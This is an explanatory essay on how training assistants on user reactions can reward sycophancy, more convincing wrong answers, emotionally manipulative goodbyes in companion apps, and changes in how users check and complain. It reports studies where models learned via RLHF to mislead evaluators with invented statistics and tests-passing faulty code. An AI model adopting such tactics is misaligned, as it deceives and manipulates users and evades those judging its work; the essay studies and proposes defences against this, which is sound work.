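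Learning to agree can even raise overall accuracy. Suppose the 90% of users who aren't mistaken all state the right answer, but the assistant contradicts 15% of them. At first it is right with all the mistaken users and 85% of the others, or 86.5% of conversations. If it learns to agree with everyone, it is right in 90%. The developer would see fewer corrections and better accuracy, but the assistant would now mislead all the mistaken users, who most needed an independent answer.

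Using paid raters doesn't remove the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that replies matching a user's views were more likely to be chosen in existing human preference data. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real annotators in which training made models better at persuading them that wrong answers were right. One advantage of annotators is that the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its reply, so it can learn what pleases annotators in general but can't target the gullible ones.

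*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into training on positive preferences, because people can't easily separate a better answer from a more agreeable one. It proposes negative constraints as a sounder basis for training. The argument is reasonable for rules such as "don't invent a source", but weaker for users' corrections, which are negative signals that can favour agreement just as much as praise does.

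### Reducing the incentive to agree

A developer can start by checking factual corrections and dropping the penalty when the assistant was right, but this isn't enough by itself. In the earlier example, if the check catches 80% of unjustified corrections, accurate replies to mistaken users are still penalised 12% of the time, compared with 5% for agreeing. The check would have to catch about 92% to remove the advantage of agreeing. Looking for false agreement as well is easier than reaching that rate. If the developer also reviews replies that drew no correction and penalises 8% of the false agreements among them, accuracy becomes the better strategy.

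Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising during training while changing the rest of the result as little as possible. In the example it would be 0.55, the whole gap between the two rewards. A model that already agreed with 20% of mistaken users would stay at 20%, because the penalty doesn't reduce existing sycophancy. The developer also still needs to know which beliefs are false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training models to be truthful can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect, much as the booking filter did.

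Waiting for later evidence helps if the developer chooses the right evidence. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should catch replies people come to regret, such as a message to an ex-partner that makes things worse. But it would miss many false beliefs, since most users who visibly adopted one in *Who's in Charge?* continued to believe it. Return visits are also a poor measure, because Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to go back to the model that flattered them. It is safer to check what happened, for example whether a booking exists.

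Finally, developers need to examine the people most at risk separately. The matched messages that Jiang and colleagues used can be adapted for this. The developer writes pairs of requests that differ in one sentence, such as whether the user is anxious or calm, and gives them to the model before and after training. The effect of training on the vulnerable group is

(harmful rate after − before, vulnerable) − (harmful rate after − before, control)

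Suppose harmful replies rise from 2% to 12% for vulnerable users and stay at 2% for everyone else. The test shows an increase of 10 percentage points. If vulnerable users make up 2% of users, the overall rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, which most developers would dismiss as noise.

Pairs like these cover only the vulnerabilities someone thought to include, and a model may detect others. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, which contain the relevant cues. The highest-reward conversations are a sensible place to start, because a model that has learned to exploit certain users will get some of its highest rewards from them.

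## How training can change the way users react

An assistant can also get fewer complaints because users report a smaller share of its errors. Suppose 20% of its replies contain an error and users report half of these. Halving either the errors or the reporting rate cuts complaints from 10% of replies to 5%, so complaint data alone can't show which has happened.

Users can report fewer errors because the errors in replies have become harder to notice, a problem that a better model solves. But users may also have lost the habit of checking or objecting, in which case they may go on accepting errors from the next model.

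### Ways to lower complaints or raise approval

Training could favour any of the behaviours below, because each improves a count of reactions without improving the work.

| What the model does | Likely effect on reactions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presents wrong answers more convincingly | Users notice fewer errors | Observed after training, with paid evaluators |
| Makes correction tiresome | Users stop objecting | Users describe giving up; the link to training is inferred |
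| Asks "Does that look right?" after an answer | Users say yes without checking | Inferred |
| Invites thanks | Users say thanks more often for the same work | Inferred; the nearest case is Meta's assistant, which learned to say "bye" when trained for hearts |
| Answers a goodbye with a reason to stay | Conversations get longer | Observed in companion apps; the cause is unknown |

The evidence on tiresome corrections comes from users' own accounts. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), one participant said that after learning that a task takes seven prompts, "I probably won't even try anymore." A user who gives up sends no further corrections, which would look like an improvement to a developer who penalises corrections.

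A question before answering can prevent a mistake, but "Does €2,815 look right?" would only have got a meaningless yes from Priya.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after its training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a Python program and could run their own tests.

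The researchers trained seven-billion-parameter models on three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, which imitated the simple tests people tended to write.

| Reward | Rise in human approval, points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
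|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, people rejected 59.0% of the wrong answers before training and 34.9% after. A developer counting objections to those answers would have seen about 40% fewer, even though the answers were all still wrong.

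The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

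The same people judged outputs from both versions without knowing which was which, so training had changed the outputs rather than people's ability to evaluate them, although the paper describes it as weakening that ability. The rewards also imitated deliberate judgements rather than reactions in conversation, and the models are small and old. Still, Priya would have had less time and less reason to check than these evaluators, who earned more for correct judgements.

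### Goodbyes that keep people talking

People usually close a conversation in steps, which gives a chatbot an opening to restart it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three chatbot datasets, and more often in longer ones.

The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers' software sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now", although the researchers call these "real farewells" in the paper's abstract. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to delay the user's exit. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app. The headline figure of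 37.4% is the average without Flourish, and the average for all six apps is about 31%.

To test whether an AI companion's reply to a goodbye can keep users chatting, researchers had 1,161 adults chat with one for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six scripted replies. When the companion simply said goodbye, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The four other tactics, which included guilt and pretending to grab the user's arm, led to averages of 0.93 to 1.59 messages.

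Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages, some of which were complaints. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written again, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. A developer who rewarded continued conversation would have rewarded the app for delaying people who were trying to leave.

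Complaints wouldn't reliably expose the problem either. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would respond. The guilt-inducing and coercive replies made people more likely to say they would quit the app or warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply, which was the most effective at delaying exits, did neither. Training that penalised replies for drawing complaints could therefore remove the guilt-inducing and coercive replies but keep the "one more thing" reply.

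De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else, and the audit doesn't show that anyone intended it. Some apps offer characters written by users, so a model might be playing a clingy character. The experiments measured a single goodbye, so they can't show whether people change how they say goodbye after months of such replies.

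### How users adapt over time

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Requests containing "please" or another marker of politeness or friendliness fell from 16.2% to 10.9%. The share of task requests that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%, as more people pasted in a text and left ChatGPT to infer what they wanted. The prompts came from conversations people chose to share, and ChatGPT gained many new users in between, so the figures don't show that individual users changed how they wrote prompts.

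*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individual users changed little, with their messages becoming 6% to 10% more complex, judging by sentence length. Changes across the whole user population were about three times as large, mostly because newcomers wrote differently from the start. The study didn't measure corrections or thanks, but the same caution applies to both, since a fall in corrections may only mean that different people have started using the assistant.

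Users seem to form habits early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users and found that the regular users among them settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions. Regular users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Some of them were surely polite already, and although the researchers adjusted for differences between users, they say the data can't establish cause. Users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began trying new phrasings again, so a new model can disrupt old habits.

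People may decide early whether correcting an assistant is worth the trouble, though nobody seems to have tested this. If they do, an experiment on long-standing users could miss a new model's effect on how users react. The effect would show up in people who had only ever used the new model.

Users' manners can also shift within a single session. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness declined faster with an AI than with another person, and a human-like avatar slowed the decline. Adding an avatar could bring in more thanks for the same replies. Shao and colleagues classed users as polite in only 5.6% of Claude conversations and blunt in 81.5%, so a small change in manners could affect the reward signal more than a real change in quality.

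Trust may affect how users react more than manners do. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition found a chatbot more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions. People who trust an assistant more may check it less, so they may not discover when their trust is misplaced. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people mostly ask about things they don't know, and that outside evidence of an error often arrives late, has several possible causes or never comes.

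None of these studies compared users of a model trained on reactions with users of a similar model trained without them, so they show that users' habits can change, but not that this kind of training changes them.

### Why training might favour changing the user

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its readers or by making their clicks easier to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. This isn't always bad, since a collision alarm is supposed to change how people drive.

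An incentive to change users can exist without affecting training. If a model learns only from the reaction to each reply, its reward doesn't include the effect of today's reply on next month's complaints. Krueger and colleagues tested how easily this protection fails, using a game in which a learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point on the next turn. Learners trained only on the immediate reward almost never cooperated. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many learners then cooperated, probably because selection favoured those already benefiting from earlier cooperation.

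In a simulated news service, the same addition made predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations changed readers, so the result can't show how strong the effect is in real life.

Companies that train assistants also choose between versions. Meta, for example, compared each new version of its AI characters with the old one for seven days. Even if each training update uses only the user's next reaction, choosing the version with the fewest complaints over several weeks could favour one that has discouraged its users from complaining. This is an inference from toy experiments, and no one has demonstrated it in a deployed assistant.

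Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

A person whose preferences change may also judge the same reply differently before and after. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the reward a subscript, θ, for the person's current preferences, beliefs and mood, which the AI's actions can alter. If the person judges each step as they are at the time, the system maximises

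total reward = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what the system does, and sₜ₊₁ is the next situation. In the paper's example, Bob hates conspiracy theories, so the first one a system shows him scores −100. It also turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. From the third step on, converting Bob gives a higher total than leaving him alone.

The same arithmetic applies to complaints. Suppose each complaint lowers the reward by 1 point, and an assistant provokes two extra complaints by quibbling over a correction. If the user then reports a quarter of the assistant's errors instead of half, complaints fall from 10 to 5 per 100 replies, and the assistant makes up the lost 2 points after 40 replies. Training would therefore discourage the quibbling if the reward counted only the user's next few reactions, but encourage it if the reward counted a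 year of them.

Ignoring long-term effects doesn't prevent all bad influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, and only a longer-term objective accounts for that loss. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including judging everything by the person's initial preferences or by their final ones. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that, in some cases, the system could do nothing.

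### When a change in habits is a problem

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person changes with the system and how they would have changed without it. This includes teaching someone to write clearer prompts, which is not manipulation. If a user learns to name the file she wants, she gets better answers by her own standards, understands why, and can stop doing it whenever she likes. Krueger and colleagues also say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

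One of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives is a strict test for acceptable influence. It allows an assistant to behave in a certain way only if the person would prefer that to inaction in every state of mind they could end up in. Priya would approve of learning to name files both before and after she learned it. If a confident tone led her to stop opening the expenses sheet, she might be content afterwards but would have objected beforehand.

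The test lets a person's objection in one state of mind override their views in all others, so it is too strict and rules out some useful help. An assistant could fail by giving a committed conspiracy theorist good evidence against the theory, because the believer would rather not hear it. Relying on the person's later satisfaction is too lenient, because a manipulative system aims to produce that satisfaction.

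The hardest cases involve people who check less because the assistant is usually right. Checking every figure wastes time if the assistant gets one in 10,000 wrong, but checking less is dangerous if it gets one in five wrong. Developers can find out whether users' trust rises and falls with the assistant's accuracy, though this won't settle every dispute about autonomy.

### What users have agreed to

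Someone who presses a thumbs-down button can probably guess that the company will use the feedback, but someone who types "No, I meant the other file" is trying to finish a task and may not know that the message could train a model. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends explaining the difference between implicit and explicit feedback, telling people when their feedback will have an effect, and making it easy to opt out.

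Whether a provider may train on a conversation depends on its terms, the type of account and the user's settings, all of which can change. Anyone judging a product can check whether the current policy allows training on conversations and whether it explains that the company may treat ordinary replies as judgments of the assistant's answers. Permission to train on the text doesn't show that users understood their replies could be used this way.

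People who agreed to share their conversations for research may also not have imagined anyone scoring their thanks. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to share their conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their own ChatGPT histories and donated them.

Telling users that their reactions are used for training can change the data. Some will give praise or complaints strategically, and those who opt out may differ from those who stay. Developers should measure this effect rather than hide the practice. Users who opt out will also still talk to a model shaped by other people's reactions, which a privacy setting can't change.

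### Measuring a change in habits

The developer can estimate the reporting rate by having reviewers check a random sample of replies, including those that drew no complaint:

reporting rate = wrong replies that users corrected / all wrong replies found

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25%, the developer needs about 58 wrong replies from each version. If 20% of replies are wrong, reviewers must check about 290 replies per version to find that many. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% requires checking nearly 2,000 replies per version. The wrong replies should come from conversations with different users, because one trusting person's reactions to ten errors are weak evidence of how anyone else would react.

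This shows whether reporting has fallen but not why. To find out, the developer can randomly assign people to use one of two models for several weeks, then show both groups the same set of wrong replies, drawn from both models. The table gives invented results.

| Group | Errors from the old model reported | Errors from the new model reported |
|---|---|---|
| People who had used the old model | 50% | 35% |
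| People who had used the new model | 40% | 25% |

Within each group, people report 15 percentage points fewer of the new model's errors, which suggests those errors are harder to spot. Given the same replies, people who had used the new model report 10 percentage points fewer of the errors, which suggests that using it changed their habits. Planting errors in real work could harm customers, so participants should be volunteers who know some replies will be wrong. Knowing this will make them more alert than usual, so the differences between groups are more useful than the percentages themselves.

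In a live test, the comparison group uses a model that never trains on reactions, so it shows how users would have changed anyway. This group also serves as the "inaction" in Carroll and colleagues' definition. Habits may form within a few sessions, so the developer should assign new users to a group before their first conversation and analyse them separately from long-standing users. The developer should then follow the same people over time and count those who leave, because the complaint rate also falls when the users who complain most stop using the assistant.

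After two or three months, the developer can give both groups the same model. If people who used the reaction-trained model still report fewer errors than the comparison group, they have kept the habit they formed with the earlier model. If the gap closes immediately, the earlier difference probably came from the two models' replies.
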